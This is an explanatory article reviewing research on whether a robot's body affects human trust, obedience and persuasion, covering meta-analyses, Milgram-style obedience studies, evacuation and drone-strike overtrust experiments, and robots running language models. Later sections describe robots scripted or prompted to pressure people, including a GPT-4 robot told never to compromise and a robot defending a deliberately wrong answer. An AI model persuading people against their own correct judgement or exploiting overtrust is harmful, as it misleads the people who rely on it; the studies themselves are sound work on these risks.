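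In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) credit Ziemke with a simpler distinction between physical and functional embodiment. Functional embodiment covers what an agent does and can do, such as responding promptly, communicating well and completing its task. They use the idea to interpret their meta-analysis, which found no significant average advantage for physical robots in how human-like, socially present or engaging they seemed to people.

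Two robots with physical bodies can differ greatly in functional embodiment. One may stand still and talk, while the other turns towards the speaker and points at things. Fischer, Lohan and Foth's *Levels of embodiment* separated these factors by studying how people spoke to robots that differed in physical embodiment and in degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a robot can move. Physical embodiment influenced how far people treated the robot as a partner, while degrees of freedom influenced how suitable they thought it was for the task. If trust means depending on an agent to do a job, judging a robot suitable for the task seems closer to trust than treating it as a partner.

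But many useful behaviours require something that can move. Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), in *Designing persuasive robots*, tested how a robot could persuade people to follow its suggestions. In an experiment with 32 participants, the robot used bodily cues (gaze, gesture and proximity), vocal cues (changes in the way it spoke), both or neither. People complied significantly more when the robot used these cues, and the bodily cues worked better than the vocal ones.

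Both sides can cite this result. The robot had the same body throughout, so the body alone didn't produce the extra compliance. A company that installed a motionless robot would miss much of the benefit. But a smart speaker can copy only the vocal cues, which were less effective. An animated character could also look and gesture, but it couldn't walk up to someone.

The sensible conclusion is that a body can matter because of the behaviour it allows. This claim is weaker than saying that bodies don't matter, and easier to defend. A designer can apply it by asking whether the job needs any behaviour that a screen or speaker can't provide.

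### Trust in an agent with no body

Researchers can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing any hardware. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) did this with a text chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0, in more than 2,000 exchanges with 115 people. Participants typed questions about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and all knew they were talking to an AI.

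Hidden instructions made the chatbot show each of two qualities at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The qualities were warmth and competence for 58 people, and cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone thinks or feels, and affective empathy means appearing to share the feeling. Each person had 18 exchanges with the chatbot, covering all nine combinations of levels, and rated it on seven-point scales after every second exchange.

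| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in rated human-likeness | Change in rated trust | Change in rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant | Not significant |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, almost four times that of warmth, but it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. The topic of conversation had no significant effect on trust either, although people found the chatbot more human-like when they discussed relationships or health.

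The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret. The instructions meant to increase it raised ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but raised ratings of its competence by 0.80. People may have trusted it more because its answers seemed more capable rather than because they felt understood. Warmth also made the chatbot seem slightly more competent. The experiment shows that changes in wording can affect trust, but it can't fully separate the effect of kindness from that of perceived competence.

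Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to medium added 1.97 points to trust, while raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.34. A chatbot instructed to be barely competent gives people an obvious reason to distrust it, so the large total effect partly reflects how bad the worst version was. Trust might differ much less between two good assistants.

The participants were also young, with an average age of about 21, and they only reported how much they trusted the chatbot, without having to act on its answers. Most importantly, the study had no robot for comparison. Kadambi and colleagues show that behaviour can change trust a great deal when an agent has no body, but they did not test whether adding a body would change it further.

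### What should happen when only the body changes

On a strict version of this view, trust should stay the same if the body changes and the behaviour doesn't. A robot and a speaker that give the same answers in the same voice, with the same error rate, should earn equal trust. On a more moderate version, the body may affect trust, but less than a meaningful change in reliability would.

Some results fit the strict version of this view. When Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of a speaker and a robot, they found no significant difference in trust. The health interview by Powers and colleagues fits it badly, because the copresent robot's lead in trustworthiness over the agent on the monitor was about as large as the average effect of performance on trust in the 2011 meta-analysis.

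Supporters of this view can answer that the people in the health interview had no way to check the advice. They had known the agent for less than 15 minutes and hadn't seen it succeed or fail, so they may have relied on its appearance and presence because they had little else to judge it by. If so, the body's advantage should shrink once people have seen how often the agent is right.

It is also difficult to keep behaviour the same. People read the robot Ryan's gaze better in person than on a screen, even though its animated face was the same. A defender of this view could count the clearer gaze as better behaviour, while a defender of physical presence could count it as a benefit of the body. If every advantage of a body counts as behaviour, no experiment could prove the view wrong, so researchers need to decide in advance what to hold fixed.

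A fair test would vary both embodiment and reliability. Researchers could give people advice from either a robot or a speaker, make each correct either 90 or 60 per cent of the time, and let participants lose real money by following bad advice. If this view is right, people would follow the accurate speaker much more often than the inaccurate robot, and would follow the robot and the speaker about equally often when both were equally accurate.

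## The view that it depends on appearance and on the task

Some researchers think a robot's body adds to trust when its form suits the job and can reduce trust when it doesn't. A robot with a human face, for example, might make a good museum guide but a poor warehouse guard. These researchers think this explains why experiments on robots' bodies give such different results.

People often confuse the claims that an agent is more trusted if it has a body, if it looks human, or if it behaves like a human. A delivery robot on wheels has a body but doesn't look human. An animated face on a phone looks human but has no body, and a text chatbot that jokes and apologises has neither a body nor a face but behaves a little like a person. Most of the evidence for this view concerns humanlike appearance and behaviour, because it comes from experiments that compare one robot with another.

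### Matching the robot to the job

Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, contrast two hypotheses. The positivity hypothesis is that the more attractive and cheerful a robot is, the more readily people accept and obey it, whatever the job. The matching hypothesis is that a robot's looks and manner should suit the seriousness of the task.

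They first studied appearance, using 12 2D images of robot heads in three styles, from machine-like to human-like. In an online survey, people chose between two heads at a time for various jobs. When the heads looked female, people preferred the human-like ones for most jobs, including retail clerk, aerobics instructor and museum guide, but the machine-like ones for lab assistant, customs inspector, soldier and security guard. Choices between male-looking heads generally followed the same pattern, but more weakly.

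The next two studies tested obedience. A robot asked people to exercise, and the researchers varied only how it spoke. People exercised for 53 seconds when the robot was serious and 25 seconds when it was playful. They also rated the serious robot as smarter and the playful one as slightly more obnoxious. To check whether a serious manner works better for every task, the researchers added a more enjoyable one, in which the robot asked people to taste jellybeans and combine the flavours into "recipes". People complied more with the playful robot on the jellybean task, but the serious robot still did better with exercise.

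That reversal is good evidence for matching a robot's manner to its task, because a general advantage for either cheerful or serious robots can't explain it. But the exercise and jellybean studies measured compliance without varying appearance, and a smart speaker could have delivered both scripts. The survey varied appearance, but no one in it had to depend on a robot. So it was still unclear whether a well-matched body would also have made people comply.

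In later surveys, the preferred look also changed with the setting. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, gave 228 people scenarios in which a robot worked in either production or care. Respondents trusted technical-looking robots more in production and viewed human-like ones positively in care. At Georgia Tech, Akanksha Prakash and colleagues found that most college-aged adults preferred a robotic face, while nearly 60 per cent of older adults wanted a human-looking one. Both groups wavered when they learned whether the robot was for personal care, chores, company or help with decisions.

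It can be hard to predict which robots people will think suit a task. Swayne (2017) describes a study in which retirement home residents found an assistant robot more intelligent and socially attractive when they thought it was cheery, but were more willing to accept a companion robot when its manner was serious. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State, one of the researchers, said the result surprised the team. A designer relying on common sense would probably have made the assistant serious and the companion cheery. Grassini and colleagues (2026) found that people thought robots with masculine bodies were more suitable for traditionally masculine tasks, but that a robot's physical features made no difference for traditionally feminine ones.

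These surprises are a problem for the matching hypothesis. If a match is whatever people turn out to prefer, no result can disprove the hypothesis. It is useful only when researchers say in advance which robot should work better for which task, as Goetz and colleagues did in their jellybean experiment.

### What a body leads people to expect

The fit between a robot's appearance and its task may matter because people treat a robot's body as a clue to its abilities. Suppose a hotel lobby has a robot whose arms and hands are only decorative. A guest holds out her suitcase, and the robot can't take it. She may now think less of the robot than of a speaker on the reception desk that answers the same questions just as well, because the speaker never led her to expect help with her luggage. If the robot could carry the suitcase, its arms would have helped by showing her that she could ask it to.

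On this view, trust depends partly on the gap between what people expect and what they get, and a body raises expectations. A study of two robots that worked as wellbeing coaches in a workplace seems to illustrate this. IoT World Today's *Humans Accept Robots* reports that participants who worked with QT, a humanoid, were slightly underwhelmed. Micol Spitale, the study's first author, suggested that they had expected QT to behave like a human, while the other robot, Misty, looked more like a toy and so matched people's expectations. This explanation came after the fact, and the two robots differ in more than how human they look.

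*Designing Robot Embodiments for Social Interaction* tested a similar idea in a 2015 experiment, in which 29 people met three Lego robots that varied in how realistic they looked. Each robot introduced itself as a physiotherapy assistant and asked for several exercises. Realism only modestly affected people's responses. Their engagement and their intention to use a robot depended much more on its perceived affordances, meaning what it seemed to make possible for them. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people care more about what a robot's body is useful for than how lifelike it is.

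### Human-like design across 78 studies

The broadest test of human-like design is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021), which pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. In this analysis, human-like design included how a robot moves and communicates as well as how it looks, according to IO+'s *Robots may be better than humans*.

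Overall, human-like features had a medium positive effect (d = 0.50). The average effect was 0.73 for trust and 0.88 for acceptance, but the intervals around both averages are wide, and the true effects could be a good deal smaller. The trust average is close to the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues found for a robot's performance, but given this uncertainty, the similarity is only weak evidence that a designer could gain as much from a face as from better engineering.

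The averages also cover settings with different results. Human-like features helped consistently only in social uses. In industry they can be ineffective or even harmful, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. Roesler and colleagues found no consistent effect on how safe people felt or how well they performed the task. People's behaviour improved only where the human-like feature served the task, as when a robot's gaze shows a co-worker which part it will pick up next.

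Roesler and colleagues left out studies that explicitly addressed the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. Those studies are the most likely to contain very human-like robots, for which the theory predicts a loss of trust, so leaving them out probably makes human-like design look more reliably helpful than it is. The 0.50 is best read as the effect of making a fairly mechanical robot somewhat more human, and it doesn't justify building a near-perfect copy of a person.

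The meta-analysis also does not show whether an agent needs a body at all, since it compared more human-like robots with less human-like ones. Roesler and colleagues examined the role of embodiment in a 2023 follow-up.

### A face on an industrial robot

An industrial robot arm doesn't need eyes to do its job, so it is a good way to test whether a human-like feature helps by itself. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust* (2020), Roesler and Onnasch used Sawyer, a one-armed collaborative robot with a screen above the arm. Sawyer handed boxes of Lego bricks to 44 people, mostly students, who assembled the bricks into mock circuit boards.

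Some participants saw moving eyes on the screen and read instructions that introduced the robot as a colleague named Tom. The others saw the manufacturer's logo and read instructions that described a tool with technical specifications. The arm moved the same way for everyone. Two of the 16 boxes contained a brick of the wrong colour.

The researchers expected people to trust Tom more, but participants rated its reliability at 74 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent for the version with the logo. General trust in Tom was also lower, at 72 per cent against 80, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. As a behavioural sign of trust, the researchers measured the time people took to assemble and check their boards, which didn't differ significantly between the two designs.

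Raised expectations may not explain the gap, because participants rated the two versions as almost equally human-like, and trust fell after the wrong bricks whether or not the mistake was understandable. Technical specifications may simply make a machine sound dependable. The experiment changed the eyes, the name and the description together, so it can't separate their effects. The estimate is also imprecise. Judging from the published test result, the 95 per cent interval for the nine-point gap in reliability runs from under 2 points to more than 16.

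Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021), in *Impact of Anthropomorphic Robot Design on Trust and Attention in Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, also recorded where people looked. Again, giving a cobot a human-like face did not increase trust, and people thought the robot was less reliable with the face. Their trusting behaviour was similar with both designs while the robot worked properly, but after a failure it fell more steeply with the face. This would make sense if the face had raised their expectations. The face also drew their gaze away from the areas that mattered for the task, which could be dangerous beside a moving robot arm.

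Those eyes were decorative, and their movements gave no useful clue about the arm. Lara Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch later tested eyes that did give such a clue, in a 2026 paper with two studies. *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?*, by Pupil Labs, which made the eye-tracking glasses, describes the set-up. Participants sat opposite Sawyer and tried to predict where its arm would go next. The screen showed eyes that looked towards the target, arrows that pointed to it, or nothing.

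Both eyes and arrows helped people anticipate the movement, and the eyes did so more consistently. Partway through, the cues briefly indicated the wrong target. People then looked less at the screen and more at the arm, and their trust dropped sharply. The second study found the same drop in trust with new participants.

This contrast is the most persuasive evidence for the view that fit matters. A cobot's eyes distracted people when they had no function and helped when they showed where the arm was going. However, the tasks differed, and in the later experiments the whole task was to predict the arm's movement. The result also partly supports the view that reliability comes first, since arrows helped too and trust fell when the signals became wrong. But the eyes outperformed the arrows, which suggests that a human-like signal can have an advantage when it carries useful information.

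### The uncanny valley

A robot's appearance may also put people off before it has done anything. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human. Affinity then drops sharply and the robot seems eerie. This dip, known as the uncanny valley, ends only when the likeness is nearly perfect.

Eeriness is different from disappointed expectations. The hotel guest is disappointed only once she learns that the robot can't carry her suitcase, but an eerie face can unsettle her even in a photograph. Both could reduce trust, but making the robot more capable would only fix the disappointment.

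Mathur and Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*, looked for the uncanny valley in pictures of 80 real robot faces, and again in a controlled set of edited faces. Likeability ratings showed the predicted dip in both sets. The researchers then used an investment game, a form of the trust game, to test whether the dip extended to decisions about money. They write that the valley "may subtly alter" how far people trust robot partners. Wu and colleagues (2016) cite a 2009 game by the same two researchers, in which people wagered more with mechanical robots than with humanoid ones.

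Players in such a game have little more than a face to judge by, unlike people who have worked with a robot for a month. The uncanny valley in how much people like still pictures of robots therefore looks fairly well supported in this study, but its effect on trust in a working robot is much less certain.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* reviewed 53 studies and found that many reported lower trust in uncanny agents, while others found no significant effect. Some of the studies couldn't test whether uncanniness lowers trust because they didn't produce an uncanny valley. In experiments with voices and with realistic avatars in virtual reality, for example, the most human-like versions did not consistently seem eerie or reduce trust.

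Under the stricter of the review's two standards for a proper test, researchers should use at least five levels of human-likeness, have people rate that likeness independently, and measure eeriness directly. The dip must then appear between 50 and 100 per cent human. Comparing one creepy robot with one plain robot isn't enough, since people may dislike the creepy one because it looks ill or dead. Mathur and Reichling's study is one of the few the review names as meeting all the main criteria.

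### Having a body, looking human and behaving like a human

Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, pooled 108 samples with 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, which in this paper include chatbots. They studied how human an agent seemed to its users, whereas Roesler and colleagues studied how human its designers had made it.

| What goes with finding an agent more human-like | Average correlation, r | 95 per cent confidence interval |
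|---|---|---|
| Intention to use it | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Finding it useful | 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.39 |
| Trust | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| Rapport | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.12 |

People who found an agent more human were more willing to use it, but the link with trust was weaker and much less certain, and it varied greatly between samples. Blut and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with trust in most settings lies between −0.40 and 0.78, so in some settings people who see an agent as human-like may trust it considerably less. We would expect such a spread if the effect depends on the circumstances, but we can't tell from it which circumstances matter.

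Blut and colleagues also checked whether the relationship between human-likeness and intention to use curved downwards when human-likeness was high. It didn't, and they advise managers not to worry about the uncanny valley. That advice may be too confident. The robots they give as examples, such as the child-sized humanoid Pepper, are plainly machines, and a sample with few near-human robots can't show how people respond to them. The findings are also correlations, so people who already like an agent may describe it as both more human and more useful.

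The correlation between seeming human and intention to use varied somewhat with the type of service. It was weaker for services that deal with people's belongings, such as cleaning or laundry, than for other services (0.17 against 0.36). That fits the matching hypothesis, since these services involve little conversation. But the correlation was also weaker for education and entertainment (0.28 against 0.42), although this difference was only marginal once the researchers considered other factors. Goetz and colleagues would presumably have predicted the opposite, since people in their survey wanted human-like robots as instructors and guides.

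The meta-analysis includes agents with and without bodies, so it helps distinguish the three claims. The correlation between how human an agent seemed and people's intention to use it was 0.30 for physical robots and 0.38 for agents without a body, but the gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for other differences between the studies. Seeming human was therefore about as strongly related to intention to use for chatbots as for robots, though these correlations don't measure which kind of agent people preferred. Having a humanoid shape also made no significant difference to the correlation.

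Behaviour did much to make agents seem human. Displays of emotion correlated with perceived human-likeness at 0.69, compared with 0.51 for physical features. The figure for emotion comes from only seven samples with 557 people, so the order could reverse with more data. But an agent can express emotion in text, so designers can create much of the impression of humanness without building a body.

In the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, appearing to share people's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which people said they trusted an adviser more when it looked more human, but how far they relied on its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was.

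## The view that a body wins more obedience and trust than it should

If a robot in the room influences people more than a character on a screen does, it can do so even when its advice is bad. Some researchers therefore see a robot's body as a hazard. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Responsible Personalisation* about robots that adapt to individual users. They argue that people may find a robot's behaviour harder to overlook or escape than a message on a screen, and may be more inclined to think the robot acts intentionally or cares about them. Both tendencies would make people easier to influence without making the robot more accurate. Andriella and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on trust itself have had mixed results.

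The worry is that people will follow a robot's advice just as often when it becomes less reliable. Suppose a clinic offers the same advice program on a tablet and through a robot, and the advice is right nine times in ten. If 60 of every 100 patients follow the tablet and 80 follow the robot, then with the robot 72 patients follow good advice instead of 54, and 8 follow bad advice instead of 6. Most clinics would accept that trade. Now suppose a faulty update makes the advice right only half the time. Patients should start to ignore it, but if 80 still follow the robot, 40 will act on bad advice.

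To show that a body causes this problem, researchers have to find that people follow an agent when they shouldn't, and that they do so less when the same agent has no body. Most of the well-known experiments test only whether people follow a robot when they shouldn't.

### Authority, persuasion and overtrust

A trainee might have several reasons to keep practising when a robot coach tells her to. She may think the coach is entitled to give her instructions, which is perceived authority. The coach may have changed her mind with an argument, which is persuasion. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) defines persuasion as creating or changing someone's emotions, thoughts or behaviour. Or she may trust the coach's judgement of her progress more than she should, which is overtrust. People can obey a boss they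 consider incompetent, and a sound argument can persuade them without any overtrust.

The robotics researcher Shane Saunderson, quoted in the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* (2021), distinguishes formal authority, which comes from a role such as teacher or boss, from real authority, which is control over decisions such as rewards and punishments. A laboratory robot often has only delegated authority, which it gets from the experimenter who introduces it.

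### A coach that kept asking for more practice

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested delegated authority with a method based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. Milgram's experimenter urged people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Haring and colleagues instead asked participants to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, a harmless but difficult task. They told participants to practise with help from a coach called Alex until they felt ready for a test.

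There was no test. The first four times a participant asked to move on, the coach urged more practice, starting with "Please continue with practice" and ending by calling more practice "absolutely essential". The fifth request ended the session. The coach gave the same replies however well the person had done, so participants who kept going were following advice unrelated to their performance. Participants who reached 25 images saw a made-up score slightly above the pass mark.

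In the first study, 60 civilians each had one of three coaches: a woman, the small humanoid robot Nao, or a Roomba robot with a camera and a 3D-printed shell. The coach was either in the room or on live video, which made six groups of ten. Both robots used the same synthetic voice.

| Coach | People | Average practice after first asking to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 1,292 seconds |
| Nao | 20 | 574 seconds |
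| Roomba | 20 | 588 seconds |
| Any coach, in the room | 30 | 936 seconds |
| Any coach, on video | 30 | 700 seconds |

People practised more than twice as long for the human as for either robot. The two robots got almost the same result, although one looks like a small person and the other like a vacuum cleaner. Having the coach in the room added about four minutes of practice (p = 0.054). When Haring and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop, the p-value became 0.047. The two p-values are almost equally strong evidence, although only the second is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The coach's presence had no significant effect on how many images people inspected.

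The averages for presence also include the human coach. People may find it harder to defy a woman sitting next to them than the same woman on a monitor, which could explain some or all of the four-minute difference. Haring and colleagues found no significant difference between coaches in the effect of presence, but groups of ten are too small to test this well.

Groups this small can reveal only very large differences. The gap between the human and the robots was about 1.4 standard deviations, with 20 people per coach, so it is fairly secure. The comparison between coaches in the room and coaches on video had 30 people on each side, and a rough calculation puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference at zero to eight minutes. The evidence is much weaker for a single robot. With ten people coached by Nao in the room and ten by Nao on video, the study had a good chance of detecting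 a difference only if it was at least about ten minutes, which is roughly as long as people kept practising for the robots at all. The study therefore can't settle whether a robot gains influence by being in the room.

Haring and colleagues also left out seven people who didn't finish within the hour. Some of them may have been among the most obedient participants, so leaving them out could have hidden part of any difference between the coaches.

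The study also had no disembodied assistant. The telepresent robot was still a robot, shown on video, so the experiment tested only the effect of sharing a room. Haring and colleagues suggest that future studies add a voice-only coach and a condition with no coach. Without the no-coach condition, it is hard to say how much of the extra ten minutes the robots caused, because some people may practise longer whenever anything asks them whether they are sure.

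The second study tested whether the robots had been too small and cute to command obedience, so Haring and colleagues added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The participants were 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, and all the coaches were in the room. Cadets practised for an average of 469 seconds with Baxter, 527 with Nao and 685 with the Roomba, but these differences weren't significant. Size alone evidently didn't win much more obedience. Military training didn't seem to make much difference either, since the cadets practised for about as much extra time as the civilians had.

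Participants practised for 1,656 seconds with the human coach. She was a fourth-year cadet, and most of the academy's participant pool were first-years, so her rank may have led them to practise longer.

### Where a robot's authority comes from

Other experiments have compared robots with human authorities more directly. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename files by hand for up to 80 minutes. Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can robots be managers, too?*, explain that some participants took orders from an actor in a lab coat and others from a 58-centimetre-tall Nao robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, replicated and extended this kind of experiment.

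Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, followed Milgram's experiment more closely. A professor or a humanoid robot told participants to press buttons that appeared to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. According to Science in Poland, there were ten buttons because researchers may now repeat such studies only up to a simulated 150 volts.

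| Experiment | Obeyed the human to the end | Obeyed the robot to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues, renaming files | 86% | 46% |
| Maj and colleagues, a tedious task | 75% | 63% |
| Grzyb and colleagues, pretended shocks | 90% | 90% |

The equal result for the shocks is limited evidence. Eighteen of 20 people obeyed the professor and 18 of 20 obeyed the robot, but with groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Participants may also have assumed that a university wouldn't let anyone come to harm, whoever gave the orders.

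People who think the hazard is exaggerated can point out that robots usually won less obedience than humans, and that people in Maj and colleagues' experiment also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. These results are good evidence against the fear that people will obey robots as they obey human bosses. But nearly half of Cormier and colleagues' participants kept renaming files for a toy-sized robot, and the comparison with humans doesn't show how much the robot's body contributed. A company choosing between a robot supervisor and an app needs to know whether people would obey the robot more than the app.

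Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) came closer to that question in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* by changing the robot's form. Obedience was 46 per cent for a humanoid, 38 per cent for a disc-shaped robot and 50 per cent for one that looked like a computer server. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of embodiment and suggested that a robot's perceived authority may matter more. Their groups were small, and the server was still an object in the room. Even so, if a lifelike body were the main source of obedience, people should have obeyed the server less than the humanoid.

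An agent on a screen can also get people to do things they would rather not do. In a study by Schneeberger and colleagues (2019), either a virtual agent or a human on video chat gave people up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45 per cent of participants completed all of them, with little difference between the two groups.

People may obey such agents because they believe the requests come from a researcher. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes Cormier and colleagues as saying that participants may have transferred the robot's authority to a person. Some may also have thought the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual. If participants keep renaming files because they think the university wants them to, the robot is mainly relaying instructions, and a loudspeaker might work as well.

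Saunderson and his supervisor, Goldie Nejat, kept the body the same and changed the robot's role. The humanoid robot Pepper tried to influence 32 people's answers in simple tasks, such as recalling a sequence of items. Pepper acted as the experimenter for half of them and as a helper to Saunderson, the experimenter, for the rest. With both groups, Pepper offered money for correct answers in one round and took money away for wrong answers in another. It was generally less persuasive as an authority than as a helper, and men seemed particularly reluctant to follow it when it was in charge.

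Saunderson suggests that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it. But the two versions also differed in whether a human was visibly in charge. Saunderson told Popular Science, in *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, that he wasn't in the room when Pepper was the experimenter. The helper may have done better because a person had vouched for it, in which case the robot's authority again came from a human.

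In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams stationed a robot guard at the exit of a building, where it instructed people using gestures and changes in its tone of voice. About 60 per cent complied, and they saw the robot as less aggressive than those who didn't comply. The field study had no disembodied guard for comparison. Like the experiment with Pepper, it gives little reason to think that people obey a robot more often when it is domineering.

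### Following a robot that is wrong

Overtrust is more serious when people depend on a robot for their safety. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people to a conference room. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

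When participants opened the door, they saw the robot with its emergency sign lit up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of a nearby doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 followed it. Even with so few people, that result suggests that well over 80 per cent of similar participants would do the same. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

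Participants followed the robot despite recent evidence that it was unreliable, which shows overtrust. But the experiment can't show that the robot's body caused it, because nobody received directions from a phone, a loudspeaker or an illuminated arrow instead. Several participants said the robot's sign had made it seem legitimate, and people in a smoky building may follow any instruction that looks official.

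Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, tested whether students would let an unknown robot into a secure building. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories, where signs warned residents not to let strangers follow them in. A hidden operator had the robot ask passers-by to let it in. Of the people who were alone, 3 of 16 did so, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then gave the robot a box of cookies and the logo of a fictional delivery company, and 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in.

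Since the robot was the same, its apparent purpose must have caused most of the difference. Anyone planning to misuse a robot could exploit this quite easily.

The most alarming result was that in 13 of the 15 trials where someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, they helped it anyway. There were 72 trials in total. However, the interviewers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns they had, and asked the others why they hadn't let it through. Because they asked only the helpers directly about concerns, some of the people who refused may have had the same fear without saying so. The link between mentioning a bomb and helping was also only marginally significant.

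Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, but some people had other reasons for letting the robot in. One woman admitted she did it only to share the video on Snapchat. The students were also not unusually careless compared with other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

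This experiment had no disembodied comparison either, although researchers could have used an intercom to ask people to prop the door open. The danger does depend partly on the body, because a chatbot can't roll into a dormitory with a camera or carry something out. A robot can therefore do more damage than a chatbot even if people trust both equally.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play a drone operator, with advice from either a life-sized humanoid robot in the room or an animated humanoid of the same height projected on a screen. The projection had a face and gestures, unlike a voice-only assistant.

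In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each. Symbols marked four as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. The agent agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The agent had told them that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were random.

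When the agent disagreed, people changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after a disagreement only 53.8 per cent were right, barely better than guessing. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of these cases.

The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to any of this. People did rate the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale, and those who thought the agent more intelligent changed their minds more often, so a body could have a small indirect effect. The study's estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest effect in either direction, but they don't support the idea that people overtrust mainly because a robot is in the room. Holbrook and colleagues used only virtual robots in a second experiment, and people again changed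 their answers most of the time when the robot disagreed with them. They trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like one.

This was overtrust because participants deferred to the agent without evidence that it was accurate, and they would have done much better by keeping their own answers. The term may seem harsh, since they never learned whether they or the agent had been right. Their deference was understandable, given that their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent and the agent said it could process images.

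People seem warier when they explain their decisions in their own words. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advisers on ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. These accounts are weaker evidence than a record of changed decisions, because people who defer to a machine may believe that they reached the decision themselves.

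### Robots that can argue

Most of the robots in these experiments followed a script. A robot that runs on a large language model can answer objections and find new arguments, which could make it much more persuasive.

Vonschallen and colleagues separate what an agent says from how it says it. A chatbot and a robot running the same model can make the same arguments, so a body mainly affects the delivery, for example through gestures. They also note that software of this kind, in which they include chatbots, has sometimes been more persuasive than humans. Much of the risk therefore exists without a body, and it is unclear how much a body adds.

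So far, experiments on robots offer only hints. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025), 12 people talked to a Pepper robot running GPT-4 Turbo. They divided 100 Swiss francs among fictional charities, school lessons among subjects, and the weight of a meal among ingredients. The robot then argued for whichever option the person had given the least to, under instructions not to compromise, so the option it defended depended only on the person's initial choice.

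Participants in the pilot study generally found the robot competent and friendly, even though it paused for about three seconds before replying. They responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments more relevant to them. The study was too small for statistical conclusions. It also had no disembodied version, so it can't show whether the gestures made the arguments more convincing than they would have been as text.

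In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with Furhat, a robot head with an animated face. All of them had found evidence for the correct solution before the robot proposed a wrong one and defended it. Three students accepted the wrong answer immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate, and eight held out. The researchers chose the wrong answer in advance rather than having a language model produce it, but they designed the experiment to imitate the confident mistakes that such models make.

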